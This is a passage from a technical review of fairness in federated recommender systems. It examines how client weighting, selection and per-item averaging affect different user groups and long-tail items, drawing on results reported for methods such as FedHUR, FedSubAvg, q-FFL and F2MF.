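Composite aggregation adds a third term to the client weights, meant to favour clients whose data complement the target client's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Similarity* that similar clients watch the same films, so averaging them keeps improving the embeddings of those films and leaves the rest untrained. In their test on two film datasets, averaging more of the most similar clients, from 10 up to 100, raised accuracy on the training data but generally lowered it on hidden films. As printed, however, the new term favours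 clients whose data overlap with the target's. Either the sign is wrong or the method combines two kinds of similarity. The second reading would explain why adding either the similarity term or the new term alone to data-size weights gave almost the same improvement.

*Far From Sight, Far From Mind* (Khouas, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse distance weighting to user embeddings instead of item embeddings. It uses graph recommenders, where each phone also trains on a few other users who share items with its owner. Several phones therefore hold a copy of the same person's embedding, and the server has to combine them. The server weights each copy by one over the distance between that person and the phone's owner, then blends the result with the copy from the person's own phone. That person's own copy can start with all of the weight and lose some as training goes on, because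 early embeddings are random and the distances between them are meaningless.

Two people can agree about sport and disagree about films, so *FedHUR* groups items into clusters and then into smaller clusters, and computes separate weights at each level instead of one score per pair of users. It also replaces similarity with an estimate of usefulness. Each client identifies the patterns among its items that the average of all clients fails to reproduce, and the server looks for clients that can supply them. In principle, this suits people with minority tastes, because the average reproduces their patterns worst.

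Cluster-guided item alignment, the method in *Learning to Collaborate via Structures* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no personal weights. The server averages all clients equally, sorts the items into clusters and sends back only each item's cluster label. Each client then trains its own item embeddings so that items in the same cluster stay close together. The server doesn't overwrite anyone's embeddings, but everyone gets the same clusters, and the majority has the most influence on which items are grouped together.

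### What the methods report

All five methods have results on the MovieLens 100K film ratings. The table shows how much each gained there over a plainer way of combining the clients.

| Method | What sets the weights | Compared with | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FedHUR* | Estimated usefulness, by item cluster | Equal weights | NDCG at 10: 0.344, 0.369 |
| FedEM, similarity weights only | Data share and similar item embeddings | Data-size weights | Hit rate at 10: 0.489, 0.632 |
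| Khouas and colleagues | Closeness of user embeddings | Data-size weights | NDCG at 10: 0.175, 0.179 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data share, similarity and a complementarity term | Data-size weights | Hit rate at 10: 0.488, 0.874 |
| Tu and colleagues | Nothing (equal weights, shared cluster labels) | Sending back averaged embeddings | Hit rate at 5: 0.524, 0.978 |

The evidence that similarity itself helps is mixed. *FedHUR* compared ways of weighting clients with everything else held fixed. Using one overall similarity score per pair of clients gave an NDCG of 0.3442, compared with 0.3440 with no personal weights. On the test data, similarity scores were negatively correlated with performance after averaging (−0.32 for NDCG), while *FedHUR*'s own usefulness scores were positively correlated with it (+0.32). The two correlations were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign on every test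 measure, which suggests that the most useful clients were often the least similar ones.

That experiment split the 943 users among 100 clients, so each client held about nine people. If the split was random, the differences between people would largely average out within each client, leaving little difference between clients for a similarity score to measure. FedEM treats each user as a client, and its similarity weights helped on all four datasets. So the result in *FedHUR* is probably weak evidence about phones, where every client is one person.

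Khouas and colleagues' method had the best NDCG on four of their five datasets, but on all four its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the next best method. They also removed everyone with fewer than 15 interactions, so the results don't show whether the method helps or harms the lightest users. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, only about 800 of the 5,541 users in the Amazon music data were left.

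The largest gains probably come more from phones keeping their own item embeddings than from the choice of neighbours. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a phone blends the server's mix with its own previous embeddings. The hit rate on MovieLens 100K rose from 0.67 to 0.87 when the weight on the phone's own embeddings rose from 50% to 80%. FedEM's score rises from 0.632 to 0.996 when each phone learns how much of its own embedding to keep for each film.

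A hit rate of 0.996 is hard to believe. It means the recommender put the hidden film in the top ten of 100 candidates for nearly every user, while the centralised models in the same comparison had hit rates of 0.61 to 0.84. One possible cause is how the phones pick examples of films the user doesn't like, which they draw at random from unwatched films. If the software excludes the hidden film from that draw because the user did watch it, the hidden film is the only candidate the phone never learns to score low. A phone that keeps its own embeddings would benefit from this mistake, but averaging embeddings across phones would mostly remove the benefit.

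Tu and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. In their system, phones never receive anyone else's embeddings, and adding noise to the uploads did not clearly lower accuracy. All three of their comparison variants send averaged embeddings back to the phones, so none shows how well a phone would do without the server's help. On their smallest dataset, with 204 users of a video service, their method's NDCG was 21.5% below that of composite aggregation, a gap they attribute to unstable clusters.

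Composite aggregation also did much worse in *FedHUR*, which ranked hidden films against the whole catalogue instead of a small sample. On MovieLens 100K, composite aggregation had an NDCG of 0.201, compared with 0.320 for plain federated matrix factorisation.

None of the five papers reports recommendation quality by gender, age or any other demographic group. The closest result is in *Breaking the Aggregation Bottleneck in Federated Recommendation*, which splits users into five groups by how sparse their data is. Each group did best with a different balance between the shared model and the one on the user's phone, and all did worse when the shared model replaced the phone's. But that experiment used plain averaging, so it doesn't show whether similarity weights help users with little data.

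### Fewer people with nothing useful

*Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on individual users, although its method, PMFRec, doesn't use similarity weights. The paper studies new items that nobody has interacted with yet. For each user, the server learns a separate formula that turns an item's attributes into an embedding. It then averages the result with an embedding from a global model, which it trains on the equal average of all users. As with similarity weighting, the question is how much of a user's model should come from that user and how much from everyone.

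Removing either part of the method lowered recall at 10. On CiteULike, a dataset of research articles that people saved, recall was 0.293 for the full method, 0.268 without the personal part and 0.266 with only the personal part. On job postings from the career site XING, the figures were 0.153, 0.137 and 0.118, in the same order. A model built from one person's data alone did worst on both datasets, which is consistent with the noise term in the ten-client example.

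Lim and colleagues also report the share of users with a zero score:

| Dataset and list length | Best earlier method | PMFRec without the personal part | PMFRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike, 10 items | 36.9% | 37.7% | 34.7% |
| CiteULike, 20 items | 24.2% | 25.2% | 22.9% |
| XING, 10 items | 30.3% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| XING, 20 items | 11.2% | 11.9% | 11.0% |

With lists of ten, the personal part gave about 160 of the 5,551 CiteULike users and 180 of the 5,000 XING users at least one useful recommendation. Individual scores, as measured by the Gini coefficient, were also generally more equal for PMFRec than for earlier methods, and became less equal when the personal part was removed. On CiteULike, a simpler version that kept the personal part had a slightly lower Gini coefficient at 10 than the full method, which was the most accurate version.

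These small improvements help some badly served people, but a more accurate recommender usually leaves fewer people with a zero score anyway. The results don't show whether the people who gained belong to any particular group.

### Similarity as a proxy for gender or activity

Similarity weights can sort people by gender even when nobody sets them by gender. In the MovieLens 1M ratings, 28% of users are women. Suppose that two people of the same gender have an average similarity of 0.6 and two people of different genders 0.5, with the same spread around both averages. At temperature 1, women supply 30% of the average woman's mix, close to their share of users. At temperature 0.1, they supply 52%, and men supply 87% of the average man's mix. A difference in similarity too small to reveal any one person's gender is therefore enough to produce two partly separate models. Ding and colleagues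 found that men's and women's top films differ, which makes such a difference in similarity plausible, but none of the five papers checks for it.

This sorting can be useful, since it gives the small group in the ten-client example a better model. It also has an advantage over separate averages for each gender, because a woman whose tastes resemble those of most men would be matched with men. The danger is that the score may measure something other than taste.

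The similarity formula in FedEM and composite aggregation compares whole tables of item embeddings, so it can score two users with no films in common as more similar than two who agree on every film they share. Suppose all phones start from the same table, and training moves the embedding of each watched film by a squared distance of 0.001. Chloe has watched 20 films. Ana has watched the same 20, feels the same about them and has watched 380 others. Their tables differ in 380 embeddings, so their similarity is 1/(1 + 0.38), or 0.72. A stranger who has watched 20 different films differs from Chloe in only 40 embeddings and scores 0.96.

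By this measure, light users resemble each other mainly because the models on their phones have changed so little. Chloe's model would learn mostly from other people with short histories, who provide the least information, and much less from Ana, who shares her taste. Men and women in MovieLens also differ in how many ratings they contribute, so these scores could make them look dissimilar even if they liked the same films. Comparing only the films that both people have watched would avoid this, though two light users may have none in common.

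The similarity scores are also sensitive. A server that has the scores for every pair of users and the gender of a few can predict the gender of many more. *FedHUR* suggests adding secure aggregation where more privacy is needed, but then the server would see only the sum of the uploads and couldn't identify which clients are alike.

MovieLens records each user's gender, so a researcher could easily check whether similarity weights follow it. They could add up the weights given to other women in each woman's mix and compare the total with 28%, women's share of users. Repeating this with users matched on their number of ratings would show how much of the sorting comes from activity rather than taste.

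## Which items lose when some clients count for less?

Client weights also affect which films the recommender learns well. Only the phones of people who watched a film usefully update its embedding, so a rule that gives those people less weight makes the model learn more slowly about the films they like.

### A film with four viewers

Suppose 100 phones train in every round, and four of their owners have watched a particular film. The other 96 phones return its embedding unchanged. If the server averages over all 100 phones equally, the four viewers hold 4% of the weight. Now suppose the operator halves the weight of 30 users, including these four, perhaps because their phones are old. The total weight is then 70 + 15 = 85, and the four viewers hold 2 of it, or 2.4%.

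If each viewer's phone moves its copy of the embedding all the way to the best position, the shared embedding covers 4% of the remaining distance per round with equal weights and 2.4% with halved weights. After 50 rounds, it has covered 87% of the initial distance with equal weights and 70% with halved weights.

That difference can change what people see. Suppose this film's embedding starts at zero, and Chloe's score for the film would be 0.74 once the embedding reached its best position. After 50 rounds, her score is 0.64 with equal weights and 0.52 with halved ones. A popular, fully trained film that she likes less, with a score of 0.6, ranks below this one with equal weights but above it with halved ones.

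The server could instead average each film only over the phones that updated it. If all four viewers of a film are in the down-weighted group, halving their weights then makes no difference, because the weights stay the same relative to each other. But if only two of the four are in the group, those two have a third of the influence on the film's position instead of half. Averaging per film therefore protects films that only the group watches, but not the group's influence on films that others also watch.

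### Lower popularity in the model

Slow learning does less harm the longer training runs, because only a film's viewers move its embedding and it eventually reaches the same value. In recommenders that learn from clicks or views, each phone also picks some unwatched films, treats them as unwanted and lowers their scores. Everyone else therefore pulls down the score that a film's viewers raise, and this effect does not go away with longer training.

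Suppose the model learns a popularity score for each film, equal to the weighted share of users who watched it. A film with four viewers scores 4% when all users have equal weight. If those viewers belong to a group whose weight is halved, the score falls to 2.4%, while a film with four viewers from the other group rises to 4.7%. The model then scores the second film twice as high, although both have the same number of viewers. Averaging per film doesn't fix this, because phones that drew the film as a negative example also updated its score.

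Items with lower scores are recommended less often, which can leave them with fewer viewers in the next round of data. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for recommenders in general. It cites a large field test at a North American retailer in which recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so overall sales became less diverse.

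### Rounds without an update

Client selection causes similar harm. If each of the 100 phones has a 10% chance of being selected in a round, at least one of the film's four viewers takes part in 34% of rounds ($1 - 0.9^4$). If the operator halves those four people's chance of selection, the figure falls to 19% ($1 - 0.95^4$), and the average gap between the film's updates grows from about three rounds to over five.

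For a film with 40 viewers, halving a group's chance of selection lowers the share of rounds with an update only from 99% to 87%. The group's rare favourites therefore lose nearly half their updates, while its popular ones lose about a tenth.

Real systems are much sparser than this. In *Federated Submodel Optimization for Hot and Cold Data Features*, Ding, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on click logs from 49,023 Taobao users, with 100 users per round. A product that appears in the logs of four of those users would get an update about once in 123 rounds, or about once in 245 if those users were selected half as often.

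### Evidence on popularity and exposure

*FedeRank* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct study of item popularity in federated recommendation. Its system lets users choose what fraction of their positive feedback to share, meaning the updates for items they have used. Their phones always send the updates for the unused items they drew as negative examples. The experiments used music, book and film data and gave every user the same fraction, which varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

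When users shared no positive feedback, the system behaved much like random choice, recommending many different items with very low accuracy. Sharing just 10% of that feedback was enough for the system to learn which items were popular, so accuracy jumped and the variety of recommended items fell sharply. Variety rose again as users shared more. The fraction shared strongly affected how often each item was updated during training, but surprisingly, popular items made up about the same proportion of recommendations at any fraction above zero.

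This is less surprising if the model mostly learns relative popularity. When everyone shares half as much positive feedback, every item loses half of its positive feedback and the order stays the same, but the order would change if some people shared less than others. In the film example, if only the film's four viewers halved the positive feedback they share, its popularity score would fall from 4% to about 2%, because they would still send all of their negative examples. Users who share less to protect their privacy could therefore make their own favourites harder for others to find.

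The study also says nothing directly about client weights, because only one client trained per round and the server had nothing to average. But it did vary how much each phone trained. The table shows how many different items appeared in anyone's top ten:

| Dataset | Items in catalogue | Centralised model | FedeRank, one training example per visit | FedeRank, as many examples as the average history |
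|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon music | 41,488 | 739 | 349 | 2,586 |
| LibraryThing books | 37,232 | 3,082 | 1,650 | 5,404 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3,706 | 1,444 | 1,041 | 1,326 |

More local training increased coverage on all three datasets, more than sevenfold on the music data. This matters for user features because in many systems clients with longer histories do more local training. However, Anelli and colleagues chose the sharing fraction separately for each setting, which may explain part of the increase.

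More recent work has measured how poorly federated models serve long-tail items. *Low-Pass Personalized Subgraph Federated Recommendation* (Sim and Park, 2026) studies clients that each hold data on many users and items. Under FedAvg, accuracy was 0.0924 for popular items and 0.0040 for long-tail ones. The paper's method corrects for the popularity imbalance inside each client. *Beyond Personalization* (2025) reports that federated training left item embeddings insufficiently trained on a very sparse music dataset with many items. Centralised recommenders normally have a long-tail gap too, so neither result shows how much of the gap comes from the way the server combines clients.

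No published experiment appears to change the client weights and measure how often each item is shown. Mi and colleagues list unequal item exposure and the exclusion of clients with weak devices or unusual data as separate open problems. The harm to items from client weights is therefore a prediction based on how the averaging works, and its size in a real recommender is unknown.

### Averaging each item over its own users

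The simplest correction is to undo the dilution. FedSubAvg, by Ding, Niu and colleagues, averages the changes over all selected clients as usual, then multiplies each item's change by $N/n_i$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $n_i$ is the number who have interacted with item $i$. For the film with four viewers out of 100, the multiplier is 25, which on average restores the film's change to its undiluted size.

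If clients have unequal weights, the multiplier must be the total weight divided by the weight of the item's users. With the four viewers' weight halved, it is 85/2 = 42.5. If an operator kept using 25, the model would learn the film at 59% of full speed. The experiments used the weighted version, with each client's weight equal to its amount of data.

FedSubAvg was more accurate than FedAvg on two sparse shopping datasets. The score is AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

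| Dataset | Clients | Centralised | FedAvg | FedAdam | FedSubAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon electronics | 1,870 | 0.654 | 0.523 | 0.633 | 0.641 |
| Taobao | 49,023 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.554 | 0.626 |

FedAvg learned almost nothing on Taobao in 5,000 rounds. On MovieLens, where most films have many viewers, it was only slower, taking 170 rounds to reach a training loss that FedSubAvg reached in 100. FedAdam adapts each parameter's step size to its past updates, so it doesn't need to know how many clients have used each item. It came close to FedSubAvg on MovieLens but not on Taobao. Ding, Niu and colleagues don't report separate results for popular and long-tail items, so it's unclear whether the items with the fewest users gain the most.

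The correction works only on average. If ten of the 100 phones train per round and one of them belongs to a viewer of the film, the multiplier raises the weight of that phone's change from 10% to 250%, so the embedding overshoots. For the Taobao product with four users, one user's change would count 123 times over. This may be why FedSubAvg's best learning rate on Taobao was 0.3, versus 1 for FedAvg. Dividing by the number of selected phones that updated the item avoids the overshoot, but doesn't make up for rounds in which none of the item's users were selected.

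Adding noise to protect privacy makes the problem worse for rare items. If all 100 phones add random noise to every embedding they upload, the multiplier of 25 also applies to the noise, so the film with four viewers gets 25 times as much noise as a film that everyone has watched.

The server also has to learn how many people have used each item without learning who they are. Each phone can send a list of ones and zeros through secure aggregation, which gives the server only the totals. Ding, Niu and colleagues also suggest randomised response, in which each phone sometimes reports the opposite of the truth. They call it more efficient, but its estimates are poor for rare items. With the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M and phones that report the true answer 75% of the time, the estimated count has a standard error of about 67, so the server couldn't distinguish a film with four viewers from one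 with 60.

This correction is still needed with personal weights, because *FedHUR* still sorts items into groups using a plain average over all clients, in which a rarely used item's embedding has barely changed.

### Selecting clients to refresh stale items

Another approach is to choose clients whose data will update neglected items. Qu and colleagues do this with ProxyRL-FRS, which trains a selection rule by reinforcement learning, meaning that the rule adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward in round $t$ is

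$$r^{(t)} = \lambda \cdot \text{Acc}^{(t)} - (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{Staleness}^{(t)}$$

where Acc is accuracy on validation data and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Staleness is the number of rounds since each item's last update, averaged over all items and divided by a constant. Since most items are in the long tail, they dominate the average.

Selecting clients by training loss usually requires every candidate phone to train first. In ProxyRL-FRS, each phone instead runs a small extra network that predicts its loss, and the server selects clients using only those predictions. The predictions don't show which phones hold neglected items, so the server has to learn from the reward which choices tend to refresh them.

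Qu and colleagues tested the effect of removing staleness from the reward:

| Dataset | Interactions per item | Hit rate at 20, full reward | Hit rate at 20, no staleness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 256 | 0.458 | 0.451 |
| Amazon fashion | 25 | 0.058 | 0.046 |
| Amazon video games | 8 | 0.260 | 0.243 |

The loss from removing the term was 0.7 percentage points on MovieLens, 1.2 on fashion and 1.6 on video games, so it was larger where items had fewer interactions. Qu and colleagues report a 25.4% relative drop on fashion, but that is the gain from adding the term back; the drop is 20%. ProxyRL-FRS reached a hit rate of 0.058 on fashion, compared with 0.049 for the best other selection method. It also selected more distinct clients there than any other method, so some of the benefit may come from including more people rather than from fresher items.

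These figures measure accuracy, not how often the system shows long-tail items. An item also counts as fresh after any update, however small. ProxyRL-FRS weights clients by how much data they hold. If the selected phones hold 10,000 interactions in total and Chloe's holds 20, a film that only she has watched moves by 0.2% of the change her phone computed, but its staleness still returns to zero. Combining this selection rule with averaging per item would solve that problem.

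Qu and colleagues suggest that phones could protect privacy by adding noise to the whole table of item embeddings before uploading it. Every embedding would then change in every round, so the server couldn't tell from the uploads which ones were stale.

Selecting for freshness may also conflict with treating users equally. Ana's phone can refresh 400 films and Chloe's only 20, so a rule that rewards fresh items tends to favor Ana, unless hardly anyone else has watched Chloe's films.

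### Re-ranking on the phone

The system can also reorder the recommendations without changing the model. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (Sun, Pentyala and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each phone reorders its own list so that, over many users, every item gets attention in proportion to its relevance.

Suppose two users each have the same two films to rank, with relevance scores of 0.52 and 0.48, and the top place gets two thirds of a user's attention. If both users see the first film on top, it gets 1.33 units of attention with a total relevance of 1.04, while the second film gets 0.67 units with a total relevance of 0.96. If the second user's phone swaps the films, each film gets 1.0 unit of attention. The total mismatch between attention and relevance falls from 0.59 to 0.08, and the quality of the second user's list falls by only 2%.

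To decide whether to swap films, a phone needs the total attention and relevance each film has accumulated from earlier users. Several servers hold these totals in encrypted pieces that none of them can read alone. They add random noise to the difference between the two totals and send the result to the phone. The phone then finds the best order and returns its own figures in encrypted pieces. The operator sets a minimum quality for the new list as a fraction of the original's. In tests on three datasets, this made the treatment of items fairer and lost no more ranking quality than the same method without privacy protection.

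The phone has to solve a problem with $n^2$ yes-or-no variables for a list of $n$ items. That is 10,000 variables for 100 films and about 14 million for the whole MovieLens 1M catalogue, so in practice a phone could only reorder a shortlist.

Re-ranking also depends on accurate relevance scores. If client weights have left a film undertrained, its scores are too low, and attention in proportion to those scores is too low as well, yet the film would still count as fairly treated. Re-ranking can correct for the way a list concentrates attention on its top places, but client weights distort the scores earlier, when the model is trained.

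### When fairness to items costs users

Fairness to items and fairness to users sometimes conflict. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) defines the fairest result for users as the one that gives each person the item most useful to them. For items, the platform can choose its own standard, such as making the worst-off item as well off as possible. If there are two films and the platform measures how well off they are by exposure, that standard means showing both equally often.

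Group A has 700 users who want dubbed films, and group B has 300 who want subtitled ones. Each user is recommended one film, either dubbed or subtitled, and has a satisfaction of 1 if it is the kind they want and 0 otherwise. In the last two rows, every user instead has a satisfaction of 1 with the dubbed film and 0.8 with the subtitled one.

| Situation | Shown the dubbed film | Shown the subtitled film | Average satisfaction |
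|---|---|---|---|
| Different tastes, subtitled film undertrained | 900 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Different tastes, everyone gets their favourite | 700 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Different tastes, equal exposure | 500 | 500 | 0.80 |
| Same taste, everyone gets their favourite | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Same taste, equal exposure | 500 | 500 | 0.90 |

In the first row, low client weights for group B have left its subtitled film undertrained, and 200 of the group's members get the wrong recommendation. Correcting the weights or the averaging moves the system to the second row, which helps both the film and the people who want it. Equalizing exposure then helps the film further but gives 200 people in group A something they don't want. If everyone has the same taste, the subtitled film gets no exposure even though people like it nearly as much, so equal exposure conflicts with users' preferences from the start.

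Rampisela similarly points out that showing niche films to a general audience improves item fairness if exposure is the only measure, but makes users less satisfied. Klimashevskaia and colleagues add that recommending popular items isn't unfair in itself, since they may be better or have wider appeal. They also reviewed 123 papers on popularity bias and found that the research relies almost entirely on offline experiments, so there is little evidence on how people react when a system shows them more long-tail items.

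An operator can limit the harm to users by checking each list after changing it. *FAIRGate* (2026) requires this check before delivering a list, because improving exposure can move the recommendations away from the kinds of content a person has chosen before. In a federated recommender, the phone could run such a check without uploading anything, since it already holds its owner's history.

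## How can the weights be corrected?

Averaging each film's embedding over only the users who watched it helps rare films, but it doesn't change the balance between those users. If 70 men and 30 women train a film's embedding, the men still have 70% of the influence over it. An operator can change that balance by fixing each group's share of the weight, giving more weight to users with a high loss, scaling one group's updates up and the other's down, or keeping a separate average for each group. Some methods for federations of companies instead weight each company by how biased its model is.

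### Fixed shares for each group

An operator can fix group $g$'s total weight at $T_g$ in advance. If $n_g$ of its members take part in a round, each gets a weight of $T_g/n_g$. In the one-number model, where 700 users in group A want dubbed films and 300 in group B want subtitled ones, giving each group half the weight brings both groups' losses to 0.25.

The cost of this rule is noise. A phone holds little data, so its update contains a random error, and averaging many phones cancels most of these errors. When a few phones carry half of the weight, their errors no longer cancel. If the small group has a share $s$ of the users and gets half of the weight, the variance of the average is higher than with equal weights by a factor of

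$$\frac{1}{4s(1-s)}$$

With 100 phones per round, this gives:

| Small group's share of users | Weight of one member relative to one user in the large group | Noise relative to equal weights | Rounds with no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.2 | Almost none |
| 10% | 9 | 2.8 | Almost none |
| 3.5% | 28 | 7.4 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 25 | 37% |

Under-18s make up about 3.5% of MovieLens 1M users, so giving minors and adults equal total weight would make each minor count as much as 28 adults. When a round includes no minors, the server has no one to assign their weight to. In the one-number model, the average loss over all users also rises by the factors in the noise column.

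A compromise is to make each group's share proportional to the square root of its size. Minors would then have 16% of the weight, up from 3.5% when all clients are weighted equally. The noise would be 1.5 times that of equal client weights, compared with 7.4 times if the two groups had equal shares. If minors wanted subtitled films and adults dubbed ones, the minors' loss would fall from 0.93 to 0.71. With two groups, this rule at most doubles the noise relative to equal client weights.

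Fixed shares also don't depend on how well the model serves each group. If two groups want the same films, equal shares add noise without correcting any unfairness.

### Weights that follow the loss

Weights can instead depend on the loss, which each phone can compute without knowing its owner's group. The extreme version is minimax training, which minimises the highest loss of any user. In the one-number model, this also gives both groups a loss of 0.25.

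Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, consider minimax training too rigid and note that researchers had tested it with only two or three devices. They propose q-FFL, an adjustable version based on a rule for sharing capacity in wireless networks. With $w_u$ for the weight a user would normally have and $L_u$ for their loss, q-FFL minimises

$$\sum_u \frac{w_u}{q+1}\,L_u^{\,q+1}$$

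The slope of this expression is $\sum_u w_u L_u^{\,q}\,\nabla L_u$, so each user's weight is in effect multiplied by their loss to the power $q$. At $q = 0$, the multiplier is 1 and the method is ordinary averaging. At $q = 1$, someone with twice the loss counts twice as much, and very large values of $q$ approach minimax training. For the film service, with equal starting weights:

| $q$ | Group B's influence | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average over users |
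|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| Minimax | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The row for $q = 1$ matches the result of selecting phones in proportion to their loss, because both rules multiply a user's influence by the loss.

Raising the loss to a power also changes how steep the objective is, so a step size that works at $q = 0$ may be too large or too small at $q = 5$. Li and colleagues' training method, q-FedAvg, corrects for this automatically. Let $a$ be the step size that works best at $q = 0$, and let $g_u$ be the difference between the model a phone received and the one it trained, divided by $a$. The server computes

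$$\Theta^{t+1} = \Theta^{t} - \frac{\sum_{u \in S_t} L_u^{\,q}\,g_u}{\sum_{u \in S_t} h_u}, \qquad h_u = q\,L_u^{\,q-1}\lVert g_u\rVert^2 + \frac{L_u^{\,q}}{a}$$

where $h_u$ estimates how steep the objective is for that phone. An operator can therefore try several values of $q$ after tuning the step size once. The server needs only the two sums, so secure aggregation could hide each phone's loss.

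q-FFL cut the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average while keeping the same average accuracy, but it was tested on federated datasets that weren't for recommendation. Li and colleagues measure fairness across individual devices, not across groups such as men and women. If most of the inequality is between people of the same gender, as it often is in recommenders, the method could make individual scores much more even but hardly change the gender gap.

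A high loss can come from erratic ratings rather than a poor model, which is a problem here as it is when the server selects clients by loss. If erratic ratings add 0.5 to the loss of everyone in group A, A's loss with equal weights is 0.59 and B's is 0.49. Minimax training therefore moves the shared number towards A and raises B's loss to 0.56, although B was the group the shared model served badly.

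In a recommender, a low training loss can also be misleading. Chloe's phone has 20 ratings and might have a user embedding of 32 numbers, which is enough to fit those ratings almost perfectly with nearly any film embeddings. Her training loss would be close to zero even if her recommendations were poor, and a rule that gives more weight to clients with higher loss would give her very little. The phone should therefore measure the loss on ratings held out from training, although Chloe has few to spare.

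q-FedAvg remains a common baseline. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, compared it with four other earlier methods on two sets of images. It was the most accurate of the five on pictures of clothing (88.4%) and third on the harder set (62.8%). CoRe-Fed, their own method, reached 89.1% and 72.2%. It gives more weight to clients who have seldom taken part recently and less to clients whose data look unlike the average. In a recommender, the first adjustment would help people with old phones, and the second would count against anyone with unusual tastes.

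### Scaling each group's updates

F2MF, the method that has each phone scale its own update, aims directly at the group gap. Liu and colleagues start from the objective

$$\sum_u L_u + \lambda\,|A-B|^{\rho}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two groups' average recommendation quality. They define a user's quality as minus their loss.

Suppose men are the better-served group, with average quality $A$. A change in one man's loss affects the gap only through $A$, so the slope of the second term for him is

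$$-\frac{\lambda\,\rho}{|G|}\,|A-B|^{\rho-1}\,\nabla L_u$$

where $|G|$ is the number of men. For a woman, the sign is positive and $|G|$ is the number of women. Adding the slope of the user's own loss and leaving out $1/|G|$, as Liu and colleagues do, gives

$$D\,\nabla L_u, \qquad D = 1 - \lambda\,C\,|A-B|^{\rho-1}$$

with $C = \rho$ for the better-served group and $C = -\rho$ for the other. Each phone multiplies its update by $D$. Beyond the usual uploads, the phones and the server only have to exchange the group averages, which Liu and colleagues protect with random noise.

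Omitting $1/|G|$ changes the weights substantially. MovieLens 1M has 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$ the full formula would scale men's updates by 0.9999 and women's by 1.0003, which has almost no effect. F2MF, which omits the term, scales them by 0.5 and 1.5. A much larger $\lambda$ in the full formula could bring the men's factor down to 0.5, but the women's factor would then be 2.27. The full formula moves weight from men to women and keeps the total constant, whereas F2MF's factors shrink the total to 78% of its normal size. That may be one reason why Ding and colleagues found that F2MF tends to learn slowly.

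When $\rho = 1$, the factors also don't depend on the size of the gap. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the better-served group has a factor of 0.5 and the other group 1.5. In the one-number model, the 700 users who want dubbed films then count as 350 and the 300 who want subtitled ones count as 450, so training moves the shared number from 0.3 towards 0.56. When it passes 0.5, the users who want subtitled films become the better-served group and the factors swap. The target is now 0.125, so the number falls back below 0.5 and the factors swap again. Each swap comes a round late because the server sends out the group averages from the previous round.

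Swapping starts when $\lambda$ exceeds the difference between the groups' shares of users, which is 0.4 in this example. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the number settles at 0.44, with losses of 0.20 for the larger group and 0.31 for the smaller one. Setting $\rho = 2$ is gentler, because the factors approach 1 as the gap closes. With $\rho = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.21 and stays there. Liu and colleagues used $\rho = 1$ because they found that $\rho = 2$ changed little when the gap was already small.

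Their experiments show the same kind of threshold. They varied $\lambda$ from −0.7 to 0.9, using negative values to check that they could also widen the gap, and ran a centralised version of the method alongside the federated one. With users grouped by activity and $\lambda$ below the threshold, both versions could remove almost all of the gap in loss, and negative values widened it by up to 50%. Above the threshold, the gap stayed near zero, but the factors swapped frequently and recommendation accuracy changed drastically.

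On MovieLens 1M, the federated version was most accurate near $\lambda = 0$. The centralised version was most accurate at about −0.3 for lists of ten and 0.3 for lists of 50. As the gap in loss closed, other measures of the gender gap also tended to improve, but those of the activity gap did not always. The five age groups were the hardest to control. A group whose quality is close to the average can easily cross it, and each crossing swaps the group's factor. In federated training, the correction changed the age gap by less than 10%.

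### How much of the gain comes from the correction?

*No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* applies the same scaling rule to a graph network in a method called F2PGNN. It describes the result as a 47% to 99% reduction in unfairness compared with the state of the art, which was F2MF. The table shows the gaps in rating error with the correction off ($\lambda = 0$) and at its strongest setting ($\lambda = 0.9$):

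| Data and grouping | F2MF, off | F2MF, strongest | F2PGNN, off | F2PGNN, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, gender | 0.1242 | 0.1213 | 0.0539 | 0.0491 |
| MovieLens 100K, activity | 0.2452 | 0.2290 | 0.0811 | 0.0804 |
| MovieLens 1M, gender | 0.2441 | 0.2396 | 0.0420 | 0.0367 |
| MovieLens 1M, activity | 0.8797 | 0.7910 | 0.0724 | 0.0379 |
| Amazon films, activity | 2.5444 | 2.5157 | 0.0157 | 0.0052 |

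For gender on MovieLens 1M, changing the model cut the gap from 0.2441 to 0.0420, and the correction then cut it to 0.0367. The model change accounts for 97% of the total reduction.

The correction worked better when users were grouped by activity. It roughly halved F2PGNN's remaining gap on MovieLens 1M and cut it by two thirds on the Amazon data, but removed only 1% of it on MovieLens 100K. Accuracy stayed mostly the same. The rating error on MovieLens 1M fell from 1.212 to 1.183 with users grouped by gender, and on MovieLens 100K it rose from 1.244 to 1.276.

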